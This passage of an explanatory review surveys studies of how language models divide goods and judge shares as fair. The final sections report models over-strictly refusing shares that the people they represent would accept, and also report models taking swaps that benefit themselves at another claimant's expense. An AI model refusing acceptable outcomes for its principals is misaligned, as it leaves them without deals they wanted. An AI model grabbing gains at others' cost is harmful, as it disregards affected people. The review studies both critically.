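| Ben | 25 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Cara | 2 | 1 | 45 | 52 |

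Four divisions account for most of the students' answers and include every model's most common one.

| Ana, Ben and Cara get | Values | Students | Most common answer of |
|---|---|---|---|
| D; A and B; C | 45, 45, 45 | 32.6% | no model |
| A; B and C; D | 48, 60, 52 | 28.1% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (57%), GPT-4o (43%) |
| A; C; D (B discarded) | 48, 40, 52 | 18.4% | Gemini 1.5 Pro (29%) |
| A; B; C and D | 48, 20, 97 | 7.9% | Llama 3 70B (69%) |

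Simple procedures can produce each model's most common answer. If each person gets the good they value most, Ana gets A, Ben gets C and Cara gets D, which leaves only B. Throwing B away produces Gemini's answer, and giving it to Ben, who values it most, produces the answer of GPT-4o and Claude. Giving each good in turn to whoever values it most produces Llama's answer. The equal division gives nobody their favourite good, so a planner who starts by giving people their favourites can't reach it.

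Hosseini and Khanna found item-by-item procedures like these in the models' explanations, along with mistakes in carrying them out. In another four-good problem, GPT-4o gave three people one good each, worth 47, 48 and 20 to them. It then wrote that the remaining good should go to the person with the lowest total, but gave it to the person with 47, who valued it at 5. The resulting division, worth 52, 48 and 20, is neither envy-free nor Pareto optimal, whereas following the stated rule would have produced 47, 48 and 43, which is both.

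The gaps between people in the original problems are mostly small, so a model might ignore them. Hosseini and Khanna therefore widened the gaps in two problems by changing the valuations. One of the new problems allowed a division worth 50 to each person, but GPT-4o proposed it in 10% of runs, Claude in 6%, Gemini in 3% and Llama never. Claude mostly chose a division worth 60, 75 and 35, and Llama mostly chose one worth 60, 125 and 20. Avoiding waste can't explain either choice, because an available division worth 60, 50 and 65 improved on equality without leaving anyone with less than 50.

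### A payment that makes everyone equal

Three of the ten problems add a little money, which the planner can split in any way. In one of them, Ana values goods A, B and C at 45, 30 and 25, Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25, and Cara values them at 50, 5 and 45. The planner also has five units of money, each worth one unit of value to anyone. If Ana gets A, Ben gets B and Cara gets C, their shares are worth 45, 40 and 45. Giving Ben all the money then brings everyone to 45.

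This problem is a better test of equality than most of the others because the equal division also satisfies Rawlsian maximin and is Pareto optimal, so a planner can choose it without wasting anything. Among the students, 55.1% found the equalising payment, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's runs, 2% of Gemini's and none of Claude's or Llama's.

The models didn't use the money to prevent envy either. With 45 each, Cara would still prefer Ana's good, which she values at 50. Giving the five units of money to Cara instead of Ben removes that envy, and 12.7% of the students did this. Gemini proposed it in 4% of runs, and the other models never did.

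Hosseini and Khanna wrote four further problems themselves, and the results suggest what goes wrong. In one, two people both value good A at 60 and good B at 40, and there are 50 units of money. Whoever gets A should receive 15 and the other person 35, so that both end up with 75. Every model except GPT-4o tended to split the money evenly, which leaves one person with 85 and the other with 65. An even split is the typical answer in a dictator game, but it is unfair here because it ignores the value of the goods each person gets.

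### Choosing from a menu

Hosseini and Khanna tested whether the models disliked equal divisions or merely failed to find them. For each of five problems, they listed four or five divisions and asked the models which was fairest. In four of the problems, the options were the students' most popular answers. The fifth was the three-good problem with Ana and Ben. Each option said who would get what but not how much each share was worth, so the models still had to add up a few numbers.

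GPT-4o now chose the perfectly equal division in more than 60% of runs in every problem. In the four-good problem with Ana, Ben and Cara, its rate rose from 1% to more than 80%. Claude had never proposed the equal division in that problem, but now it also did so in more than 80% of runs. Its rate fell below 70% only in the money problem. Gemini and Llama didn't shift toward equality. Across the five problems, Gemini chose it in less than 2% of runs and Llama in less than 1%. In every problem, Gemini most often chose the division with the highest total.

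Hosseini and Khanna describe GPT-4o's menu choices as closer to human preferences. The choices were closer in their attention to equality, but in the six-good problem GPT-4o favoured equality much more than people did. GPT-4o and Claude chose an allocation worth 45 to each person in more than 80% of runs, although the menu included the students' favourite, worth 52, 48 and 51. Compared with that option, their choice removed a gap of four points but left all three people worse off. The students had no menu, however, and might also have chosen equality more often if they had seen it listed.

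Another set of menus left out the equal division. In one of these, the least unequal option gave three people 45, 45 and 25. The next option gave them 48, 45 and 25, so one person got three more and nobody got less. GPT-4o chose the least unequal option in 89 of 100 runs and the next one in 11, while Claude chose them in 73 and 3 runs, respectively. Gemini chose the option with the widest gap (92, 45 and 20) in 93 runs, and Llama chose it in 73.

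The preference for small gaps was weaker when the options involved money. GPT-4o chose the smallest gap, 10 points, in 53 runs and an option with a gap of 20 in 46 runs. Claude spread its answers over several options and chose the smallest gap in 43 runs.

Telling the models what percentage of people had proposed each division also changed the most common choice of Gemini, Llama and Claude in two of the problems. In the six-good problem, where few people had chosen equality, GPT-4o chose it less often after seeing the percentages. This could be a reason to leave such percentages off the menu, at least if the aim is to learn what the model itself treats as fair.

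In a separate version, each option came with its payoffs and the names of the standards it met. Llama's most common choice then switched to a perfectly equal division in four of the five problems, while Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o moved towards Rawlsian maximin in some of them. Hosseini and Khanna suspect that words such as "equitable" and "maximin" influenced the models' choices. But this version also did the addition for them, so Llama may not have chosen the equal division on the plain menus because it hadn't calculated which option was equal. A menu with payoffs but no labels would distinguish the two explanations.

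### Asking for a particular standard

If a model can't divide goods equally even when told to, its usual answers are weak evidence of whether it values equality. Hosseini and Khanna replaced the request for the fairest division with an explicit aim, such as giving everyone exactly the same value or maximizing the total value. The table shows how often each model succeeded in two of the problems, the three-good problem and the problem with five units of money.

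| Model | Equality, three goods | Highest total, three goods | Equality, with money | Highest total, with money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16% | 88% | 37% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1% | 99% | 7% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 99% | 1% | 34% |

Even in the smallest problem, the models usually found the highest total but rarely an equal division. In the six-good problem, no model reached exact equality in more than 3% of runs. Rawlsian maximin was easier. Claude achieved it in 87% of runs in the three-good problem and 77% in the money problem.

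Hosseini and Khanna also tried personas, telling each model that it cares about a certain standard. This had much the same effect as giving the model an explicit aim. With a persona that cares about equality, GPT-4o equalised in about 17% of runs across four problems, and the other models equalised much less often.

Adding a worked example to the prompt raised the rate of equal answers in two problems but not in a third. The prompt went through the three-good problem and explained which division met which standard, then asked for the fairest division in a new problem. GPT-4o's rate of equal answers in the money problem rose from 8% to 22%, and Claude proposed equality in 44% of runs in another four-good problem. In the problem with Ana, Ben and Cara, the rate stayed at 3% or less for every model. Equality and Rawlsian maximin lead to the same division in the first two problems but to different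 divisions in the third, so the example may have encouraged helping the worst-off person more than it encouraged equality.

### Wording, order and role

When Hosseini and Khanna asked for "an allocation", the "most desirable" one or one acceptable to all, instead of the "fairest" one, every model shifted towards the highest total. In problems where only one division had the highest total, every model chose that division most often when asked for "an allocation" or for the "most desirable" one. An assistant might therefore divide things differently depending on whether the user asks for a fair division, even when the people's claims are the same.

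Changing the order of the goods or people had large effects, though it shouldn't matter. Claude's most common answer to one four-good problem fell from 77% of runs to 4% when the people appeared in a different order. Reordering the goods as well brought it back to near its original rate. Llama's most common answer to the problem with Ana, Ben and Cara fell from 69% to 5% when both orders changed. GPT-4o was steadier. Its most common answer stayed the same each time, though that answer's share of runs moved by up to 23 percentage points.

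The required format had a similar effect. Normally the models explained their answer first, then put it into a fixed format. When they had to use the format from the start, the most common division changed in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o, five for Llama, six for Gemini and seven for Claude. The format listed each good with a space for its recipient, and several models became more likely to give each good to whoever valued it most. Their answers also became more uniform, but not more robust. With the format in place, Gemini gave the same answer to the six-good problem in 99 runs out of 100, but in only seven when the goods were listed in a different order.

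Making the model one of the recipients had no consistent effect on how much that recipient got. Hosseini and Khanna used nearly the same four-good problem, but put the model in Ben's place. As a planner, Claude most often gave Ben 60. In Ben's place, it gave itself 40 in 88% of runs, discarding a good worth 20 to itself and almost nothing to the others. GPT-4o most often gave Ben 60 as a planner, but gave itself 20 in his place. Gemini most often gave Cara 52 as a planner, but gave itself 97 in her place.

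But the recipient's prompt, unlike the planner's, also tells the model to find a division the other participants will accept and to assume that the proposal fails unless everyone agrees. A model that takes less for itself may be trying to avoid rejection, as proposers do in the ultimatum game, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a stake.

### Thousands of random problems

Ten hand-made problems are a narrow basis for conclusions about models in general. In an independent study, Cookson and colleagues used tens of thousands. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked for a fair division without defining fairness. The models had to hand out every good and were told to return only the division, with no reasoning.

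Cookson and colleagues created random problems by drawing a market value for each good and then scattering each person's valuations around these values. People therefore roughly agreed about which goods were valuable, but their valuations could add up to different totals. In a standard problem with five people and 15 goods, one person's valuations might add up to 450 and another's to 1,050. Maximising the total value across everyone then tends to favour the people with higher valuations.

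The researchers compared the models with an algorithm called maximum Nash welfare, which chooses the division with the largest product of everyone's valuations:

$$\max_A \prod_i v_i(A_i)$$

The product is zero if anyone's share is worth nothing to them, so the algorithm avoids such divisions when it can. In the earlier three-good example with only Ana and Ben, shares worth 80 and 40 have a product of 3,200, and shares worth 45 and 65 have a product of 2,925, so the algorithm would choose 80 and 40. If all of Ana's valuations doubled, every product would double too and the choice would stay the same, so the algorithm doesn't favour people just because their numbers are larger. It also guarantees EF1 and Pareto optimality.

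Cookson and colleagues scored how close each division came to a standard. For EF1, the score is the largest number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 such that, for every pair of people $i$ and $j$,

$$v_i(A_i) \ge \alpha \, v_i(A_j \setminus \{g\}) \quad \text{for some good } g \text{ in } A_j.$$

If Ana values her own share at 20 and Ben's share, without his best item, at 50, that pair scores 0.4. The worst pair determines the score for the whole division. The welfare score is total welfare divided by the highest possible total. The table gives average scores as percentages.

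| Allocator | EF1 | Envy-freeness | Proportionality | Maximin share | Total welfare | Pareto optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35 | 13 | 20 | 33 | 92 | 99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36 | 15 | 22 | 35 | 94 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17 | 8 | 12 | 18 | 94 | 99 |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 100 | 67 | 81 | 99 | 86 | 100 |

One badly treated person is enough to bring a division's EF1 score close to zero, however well the others do, so GPT-4o's average of 35 does not mean that 35% of its divisions satisfied EF1. Its 92 for total welfare is only six points above the algorithm's 86, even though the algorithm does not pursue the highest total. On EF1, GPT-4o scored 65 points below the algorithm.

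The conflict became sharper as people's totals moved further apart. The models' EF1 scores fell quickly while their total welfare stayed high, whereas the algorithm kept EF1 and gave up total welfare. Cookson and colleagues conclude mainly from this pattern that the models favour collective welfare. However, when there were exactly as many goods as people, the models were more likely to give everyone the same number of items, even when that reduced total welfare, which doesn't fit this conclusion well.

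The models did better on the 4,835 real problems that Cookson and colleagues took from Spliddit, a website that uses the maximum Nash welfare algorithm to divide goods for its users. Each person's valuations add up to 1,000, but equal totals don't seem to fully explain the better results, since the models' EF1 scores were also higher than on random problems with equal totals. The size of the problems may explain part of the difference. *Don't Try This at Home*, an earlier version of the study by Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, reports that about 68% of the Spliddit problems involve three people and about 63% involve six goods.

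### Context, layout and the word "fair"

The models gave similar results whether they divided objects among people, heirlooms among siblings after a parent's death, or machines among a company's teams. Each setting took up only a line or so of the prompt, and Cookson and colleagues note that more detail, such as a history of rivalry between the siblings, might have had more effect.

The layout of the valuations mattered somewhat more. In the standard prompt, each line listed one person's valuations for all the goods. When each line instead listed everyone's valuations for one good, Claude and Gemini achieved a higher total and a lower EF1 score, while GPT-4o hardly changed. (This follows the paper's results section; its introduction describes the changes in EF1 differently.) The second layout makes it easier to see who values each good most, and so to find the highest total, but that shouldn't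 affect a planner with a settled view of fairness.

Cookson and colleagues also asked for EF1 directly, with two prompts. One defined EF1 as a fairness criterion, which raised the models' EF1 scores, but the scores still fell as the gap between people's totals grew. The other posed the same task as a pure mathematics problem, without mentioning fairness or people receiving goods. With this prompt, GPT-4o's and Gemini's EF1 scores stayed stable as the gap grew, but Claude still gave up EF1 for total welfare.

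The researchers think this happens because the word "fair" leads models to mix the requested standard with their own ideas about fairness. The results for GPT-4o and Gemini support this, because the two prompts ask for the same property. But the mathematical version removed both the word and the whole story about sharing goods, so it isn't clear which mattered. Either way, the practical advice for anyone who wants a model to meet a particular standard is to state it as a mathematical condition and leave out the story.

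### Why the two studies disagree about envy

In Hosseini and Khanna's study, between 26% and 51% of each model's answers were envy-free. In Cookson and colleagues' study, the models' average scores on envy-freeness were between 8 and 15. The two studies tested largely the same models, so most of the difference must come from the problems, the instructions and the scoring.

Herreiner and Puppe's problems often make envy easy to avoid. Each person's valuations add up to about the same amount, and people often have different favourites. In the six-good problem, giving each good to whoever values it most gives shares worth 52, 48 and 51. That division has the highest total value and is also envy-free, so a model that only maximises the total will also avoid envy. The planner can also throw away a good that would cause envy, as all four models often did with a leftover good that everyone valued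 little.

The random problems have neither advantage. People tend to want the same goods, some have much larger totals than others, and the planner can't discard anything. Even the maximum Nash welfare algorithm scores 67 on envy-freeness. Hosseini and Khanna also let models write out their reasoning, whereas Cookson and colleagues required them to answer immediately by listing a recipient for each good. Hosseini and Khanna found that a similar format pushes models towards the highest total.

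The envy-free answers in the first study are therefore weak evidence that models divide goods in order to prevent envy, and the low scores in the second are equally weak evidence against this.

### Preference or difficulty

The highest total has a mathematical advantage over the other standards. When the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its goods, a planner can maximise the total by looking at one good at a time:

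$$\max_A \sum_i v_i(A_i) = \sum_{g \in M} \max_i v_i(\{g\})$$

Equality can't be judged one good at a time, because whether one person should get a good depends on everything else that they and the others receive. A model that assigns goods one by one will therefore tend to reach a high total whether or not it values a high total.

In Hosseini and Khanna's study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably fell short of equality mostly because equal divisions were hard to find. Both models usually failed to produce an equal division when the prompt told them to, but usually chose one when it was offered in a menu. Their menu choices are better evidence of what they treat as fair than their answers to the open question, which mostly reflect the divisions they could find. However, a menu may make equality more attractive by placing it next to less tidy alternatives.

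Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B are harder to interpret. They kept choosing large totals even when the gaps were very wide and they could pick from a menu without having to search. This could be a real preference for total welfare, or the same item-by-item habit if the models chose whichever option gave the most goods to the people who valued them most. Llama switched to equality once the payoffs and labels appeared, which makes a firm preference less likely in its case.

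The difficulty of the task can't fully explain the results in Cookson and colleagues' study. Turn-taking always achieves EF1 and requires only keeping track of which goods remain. GPT-4o and Gemini also came closer to EF1 when the task looked like mathematics, so they could do better than their usual divisions. Something about being asked to be fair led them to answer differently.

Yet a deliberate preference for total welfare doesn't fit all the evidence either. In the earlier version of the study, which used different random problems, Cookson and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse on both EF1 and total welfare than an algorithm that gives each good to whoever values it most. On the larger problems, GPT-4o did about as well as that algorithm on EF1 but achieved much lower total welfare. A planner that was sacrificing fairness for welfare should at least have gained some welfare.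 Claude did better than the same algorithm on EF1 and better than turn-taking on total welfare, so it seems to have balanced fairness and welfare.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of either study on newer models. Han and colleagues use a related set of problems, but they ask models to judge finished divisions instead of producing them. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) is the closest test of whether models can find a division. It tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B on tasks such as assigning houses to people and matching two groups with each other, where people rank the options instead of giving them numerical values.

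The models often chose outcomes that didn't meet the standard they appeared to be aiming for, even when they only had to select from a list. They also tended to compare bundles by their single best item, sometimes preferring one highly ranked item to 20 others, although the rankings didn't establish which bundle was better. Accuracy fell quickly as the number of people grew. But these problems involved between 10 and more than 100 people, so the failures don't imply that the same models would struggle to divide four goods among three people.

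Hosseini and colleagues found that the models did better when they could write and run programs, largely because they could check every possibility in small problems. In the six-good problem, a short program can list every possible division almost instantly. An assistant that can run code should therefore be able to find the equal division, and its choice would then depend much more on which standard of fairness it applies.

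Evidence is mixed on whether models favour total welfare or equality. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) reports that models allocating resources tend to favour total welfare, often producing severe inequality. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, to choose between competing values in medical dilemmas. All eleven favoured justice over the other medical principles, and they mostly interpreted justice as equal distribution, less often as priority for those in greater need. The difference between these results resembles the one between producing a division and choosing from a menu, though the studies also differ in models, subject matter and wording.

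## Judging whether a given share is fair

When models had to plan a division themselves, they often failed to find one, and in those cases their choices couldn't show what they treated as fair. Han and colleagues avoided this by showing models a finished division and asking about one person's share. Their main results cover Phi-4 (14B), Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5.6-Terra and DeepSeek-70B, a Llama model trained to imitate R1. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest of these, as a balanced model for everyday work, a step below the flagship Sol.

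Han and colleagues gave the models the same questions that Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025) had used in a survey of 150 people for *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*. They paired each person with a simulated participant, which got the same ten questions in the same order and could see its own earlier answers. This gave about 1,500 answers per model, each paired with a human answer.

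The 150 people were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States or Canada, all with a good record on the platform. Each earned one dollar regardless of their answers, and the other claimants were fictional. Nothing in the questions made one claimant needier or more deserving than another, so the survey can't show how people weigh need or merit.

### The pirate question

In the simplest version, the model plays one of four pirates who have found a treasure of ten items. To the model, the items are worth between $1 for a rum barrel and $43 for a trophy, and $236 in total. It receives the trophy and a jacket, together worth $73 to it, and the other pirates split the rest. The prompt ends with a yes-or-no question about whether the share is acceptable.

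A quarter of $236 is $59, so a share worth $73 is proportional for this pirate. The pirate's maximin share is $55, because no way of sorting the items into four piles makes the least valuable pile worth more than that. A share worth $57 would meet the maximin standard but fall $2 short of proportionality.

Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues drew the values at random between 1 and 50, then assigned the items at random until the division met the standard they wanted. Besides envy-freeness, EF1, proportionality and the maximin share, they used *proportionality up to one good*. A share meets this standard if adding one item from somebody else's bundle would bring it up to a quarter of the treasure's value. They also included very small shares, worth less than the maximin share, and large ones, worth at least half the treasure. To keep the categories apart, they chose maximin and up-to-one-good shares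 that were worth less than a quarter of the treasure to the participant, and EF1 shares that still left the participant envious.

Each participant, human or simulated, saw one of five versions.

| Other pirates' bundles | Other pirates' valuations | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Hidden | Do you find your share acceptable? |
| Shown | Hidden | Do you find your share acceptable? |
| Shown | Hidden | Would you keep your treasure or swap? |
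| Shown | Shown | Do you find your share acceptable? |
| Shown | Shown | Would you keep your treasure or swap? |

Only 30 people answered each version, so comparisons between versions are less certain than the 1,500 answers might suggest.

### A sharp line at one quarter

When participants could see only their own bundle, people accepted 85% of the proportional shares and 78% of the shares that were one item short of a quarter. Hosseini and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these rates. Phi-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both accepted all 60 proportional shares in this version, but of the 120 maximin and up-to-one-good shares, Phi-4 accepted only four and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted one.

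In one question, the ten items are worth $193 to the claimant, whose share is worth $47. That equals the claimant's maximin share but is $1.25 less than a quarter of the total. A model with a strict cutoff at one quarter rejects it, while most people accept shares like this.

People also have a cutoff, but a lower one. Han and colleagues estimate that a typical person accepts about 5% of the very small shares. On average, these shares were worth less than the maximin shares by about a tenth of the treasure's total value. Hosseini and colleagues think the maximin share explains people's cutoff well, but a simpler rule, such as wanting roughly a fifth of the treasure, might explain it about as well.

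The next table gives the percentage of shares that people and models accepted across the five versions, counting a decision to keep the share as acceptance. The first and last columns leave out the version with hidden bundles, which included no envy-free or EF1 shares.

| | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin | Proportional up to one good | EF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81 | 66 | 46 | 48 | 39 |
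| Phi-4 | 97 | 64 | 19 | 21 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74 | 41 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 55 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 82 | 58 | 42 | 42 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 53 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 48 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 100 | 47 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4 |

Models and people rank the standards in much the same order, but most of the models separate them far more sharply. Although DeepSeek-70B's rates are close to the human ones, it refused 30% of the shares worth at least half the treasure when the other bundles were hidden. People almost always accept such shares. In a variant about sharing prizes, DeepSeek-70B accepted all of them when the prompt described the model as selfish, so it may have refused the earlier ones as unfair to the others.

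### Envy or self-interest

Anyone who values their own share at less than a quarter of the total will also envy somebody, because the other three bundles are together worth more than three quarters to them, so at least one must be worth more than a quarter. All the maximin, up-to-one-good and EF1 shares therefore left the participant envious, and models' low acceptance of them could reflect a dislike of envy, a cutoff at one quarter or a wish for more.

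The swap questions can't separate envy from self-interest, because a claimant who tolerates no envy and one who just wants as much as possible would both keep a bundle only if no other bundle is worth more. The versions that show all the bundles but ask only whether the share is acceptable provide better evidence. Han and colleagues estimate that when everyone's valuations are also shown, people accept 82% of envy-free shares and about 80% of proportional ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts 91% and 24%, and DeepSeek-R1 accepts 82% and 25%. These two models seem to treat envy as a reason to call a share unacceptable even when it is worth more than a quarter of the treasure, whereas people mostly do not.

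The fifth version in the list also shows who would lose from a swap. Han and colleagues sorted the possible swaps into those that help both pirates, those that help only the participant, and those that help the other pirate at the participant's expense.

| | Took swaps that help both | Took swaps that help only themselves | Took swaps that help only the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | 72% | 17% |
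| Phi-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.6-Terra | 85% | 99% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 97% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 85% | 79% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80% | 67% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 35% | 0% |

A purely selfish model would also make the swaps in the first column, so the high rates there don't show concern for the other pirate. The middle column is more informative because it covers swaps that helped the model but hurt the other pirate. Four of the models took nearly all of these, but DeepSeek-R1 took only about half as many as people did. When it had information that a swap would hurt somebody, it often kept a share it would otherwise have traded away. Han and colleagues describe models as more self-interested than people, which fits most of these models but not R1.

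The human generosity in the last column is also uncertain. It is based on seven swaps out of 41 opportunities, and some may have been mistakes. People passed up more than half of the swaps that would have helped both sides, which neither generosity nor selfishness explains well. They also had many numbers to compare, and no money depended on their answers.

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* reports that, in experiments with 2,658 participants, people judged every dictator-game split favouring the dictator less appropriate when a language model made it for a person than when a human did. People might also judge a self-interested swap less appropriate when a model makes it on somebody's behalf, although nobody in those experiments traded goods.

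### How the question changes the standard

Han and colleagues examined the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4 wrote before answering, to see which standards the models were applying. They had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, label the main criterion in each of 4,500 answers. The possible labels were "self-payoff" (considering only the value of one's own bundle), an equal split, one of the formal standards, or no criterion.

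When the other bundles were hidden, the three models checked whether they had at least a quarter of the total value in 75% to 100% of cases. They could do little else, because the prompt stated the value of the whole treasure but not what the others got. When the bundles were visible, the models' reasoning depended heavily on the question. When asked whether they would swap, they reasoned mainly about their own gain in 65% to 97% of cases. When asked whether the share was acceptable, they relied most often on proportionality if the other pirates' valuations were hidden (28% to 47%) and on envy if the valuations were shown (56% to 95%). For envy-free divisions, however, the models mentioned the absence of envy whichever question they got.

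The models may have switched from proportionality to envy simply because they used whichever comparison needed less arithmetic. The example prompts with hidden valuations state what the whole treasure is worth to the pirate, so a quarter of that is easy to work out. The examples with visible valuations leave out the total but still give the pirate's value for each bundle, so envy is easier to check.

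The labels also depend somewhat on the labeller. DeepSeek-R1 relabelled the same answers, including its own, and chose the same criterion in 77.5% of cases. All three models had the same most common criterion in 21 of 25 combinations of version and type of share under the first set of labels, but in only 15 under R1's. Envy and self-interest are especially hard to tell apart, because both involve comparing one's own bundle with somebody else's. R1 sometimes labelled such a comparison as self-interest where GPT-OSS-120B labelled it as envy.

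The answers are stronger evidence because they don't depend on how anyone interprets the reasoning. For proportional shares, with all bundles visible and valuations hidden, changing the question from "acceptable" to "swap" lowered the estimated acceptance rate from 98% to 30% for Phi-4, from 57% to 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from about 98% to 44% for people. Phi-4 evidently accepts many shares that it would still trade for something better.

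This is not inconsistent, since a person can consider a salary fair and still take a better-paid job. Han and colleagues count every swap as a judgment that the share was unfair, which seems too strong because the swap question never mentions fairness. Hosseini and colleagues, who use the same measure for people, leave open whether the two questions capture different aspects of fairness. A developer who asks a model whether its user should accept an offer may get an answer based on a different standard than if they asked whether the user should trade it for another one.

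*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) reports a similar split between judging and deciding in medical questions. Models' judgments of whether patients were responsible for harmful behaviour largely matched people's, but the models did not use those judgments to decide who got treatment.

### Changing the story or the character

Changing the story generally mattered less than changing the question. Han and colleagues replaced the pirates with burglars, siblings, competitors, refugees or just "persons", and the treasure with prizes or disaster relief. They report these tests for five models, excluding DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.6-Terra. Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments hardly changed. With the other bundles hidden, it accepted at least 98% of proportional shares and at most 5% of maximin shares in every story.

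Some of the exceptions are large, however. Phi-4 accepted every proportional share of pirate treasure but only 27% of them when refugees were sharing relief supplies. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted more maximin shares in the refugee story, 43%, up from 7%. The refugee prompt also changed the names of the items, so it isn't clear whether the models were responding to need or to something else in the text.

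Telling the model that it was generous or selfish had mixed effects too. As a "selfish person", Phi-4 accepted only 3% of proportional shares when the other bundles were hidden, compared with 100% without that description. As a "generous person", Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 35% of maximin shares, up from none, but only 37% of the shares worth at least half, down from 100%. Both of Gemini's changes make sense if generosity means taking less and leaving more for others, but they also show that a single sentence could move a cutoff that had looked fixed.

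The models also accepted fewer shares when Han and colleagues replaced "acceptable" with "fair" in the question, or asked about the whole "allocation" instead of "your share". The change to "fair" affected the advanced reasoning models less.

Fixed answers such as "yes" and "no" can distort results of this kind. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgments. But a simple bias toward "no" can't explain the cutoff at a quarter, because it would also lower acceptance of shares just above the cutoff.

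### Agreement with individual people

Phi-4 gave the same answer as its human counterpart in 67% of cases, the highest rate among the seven models, compared with 61% for GPT-5.6-Terra and 55% for DeepSeek-R1. The models matched the most common human answer to each question more often, with rates of 82% for Phi-4, 68% for GPT-5.6-Terra and 60% for DeepSeek-R1. But the 1,500 human answers cover 372 questions, so the most common answer is usually the majority view of about four people.

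Larger models and better reasoners didn't agree with people more, largely because of the strict cutoff. Models and people agreed most about very small and very large shares, where people also agreed with one another. They disagreed more about maximin, EF1 and up-to-one-good shares, which people accepted a little under half the time overall and the strongest reasoners almost always refused. More careful arithmetic doesn't help predict the judgments of people who don't rely on it. One worker in the survey had a rule of accepting anything above 25%, but another went partly by gut feeling, and a third would take a less valuable treasure if it contained items they liked.

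Phi-4's lead may also be partly due to seeing its earlier answers in the conversation. When Han and colleagues retested it without those answers, on a smaller set of questions, its agreement was only 46%. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but Phi-4 also tended to answer consistently within a session in two of the five versions.

Starting from that second test, Han and colleagues tried to train Phi-4 and Gemma on the human answers. They used 1,190 answers for training and kept 310 answers to other questions for testing. Training raised Phi-4's agreement with the human answers from 46% to 73%, but Phi-4 now answered yes every time the bundles were visible and the question was whether the share was acceptable. It had learned the most common human answer and no longer distinguished good shares from bad ones.

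Gemma's overall score fell from 56% to 50%. Its agreement on the two kinds of swap question dropped from 70% to 16% and from 58% to 18%. On the acceptability questions with visible bundles, its new scores were identical to Phi-4's, so it too had probably learned to say yes every time. Han and colleagues conclude that there is too little human data for this kind of training, but they don't rule out better results with more.

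Choosing the most common human answer to each test question would have matched individual people 81% of the time. Most of the remaining mismatches reflect real disagreement between people, which a model that always gives one answer can't represent. Han and colleagues connect this to other findings of uniform behaviour, including work on moral judgment in which models rarely express indecision.

### Why planners neglect envy and recipients don't

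These results seem to conflict with those for planners. Cookson and colleagues found that models asked to divide goods fairly favoured total welfare and left a lot of envy, whereas the models in the pirate study refused most shares that involved any envy. The models tested were different, but other differences between the studies probably matter more.

One difference is the task. A planner has to find a division that leaves nobody envying anyone else, and Cookson and colleagues didn't let the models write out any reasoning. A recipient only has to compare a few numbers. A model could therefore fail as a planner and do well as a recipient without changing its view of fairness.

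The planners also received different information, a grid of everyone's values for every good. When the pirate prompts show the bundles, they state what each one is worth to the model, so any envy is easy to see. Envy was also easier to avoid in the pirate problems, where the pirates' values are independent of one another, than in Cookson and colleagues' problems, where people tended to want the same goods. Random dealing eventually produced an envy-free division of every pirate treasure.

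The role may matter most, because a planner prevents envy for other people's sake, while a pirate who refuses a share out of envy is protecting its own interests. A model could avoid being worse off than others without trying to prevent envy between claimants. In the swaps, several models took almost every gain available at someone else's expense, which points in this direction. Hosseini and Khanna also found that models divided resources differently when they became one of the recipients, but the changes had no consistent direction and the prompt differed in other ways.

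None of the five versions includes a question about whether another pirate's share is fair. Han and colleagues suggest testing impartial observers next, which would separate the effect of the model's role from the effect of the task. Until somebody does that, the pirate results are better evidence of what a model would demand for itself, or perhaps for a user it represents, than of how it would judge between two other people.

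### Whether a stricter rule is safer

Han and colleagues argue that developers should not be reassured by the caution of the strict cutoff, because exact fairness is often impossible with indivisible goods. A model that insists on it may refuse a division that the person it represents would have accepted, blocking an agreement that would have left everyone better off. If many systems share the same rule, they may all refuse the same divisions.

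The first part of the argument is well supported. An assistant that turns down the $47 share over $1.25 serves a claimant badly if they would gladly take it. The survey suggests that many people would, at least among North American online workers judging a hypothetical treasure.

Whether a model would block the agreement is less certain. Saying "no" in this experiment carries no penalty, and the prompt doesn't specify what happens next. In Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games, where refusing means getting nothing, GPT-5 mini would accept almost any offer. That was a different model playing for money, but the contrast suggests that a model can call a share unacceptable and still take it when the alternative is worse. The models also took mutually beneficial swaps much more often than people did, which should make some agreements easier to reach.

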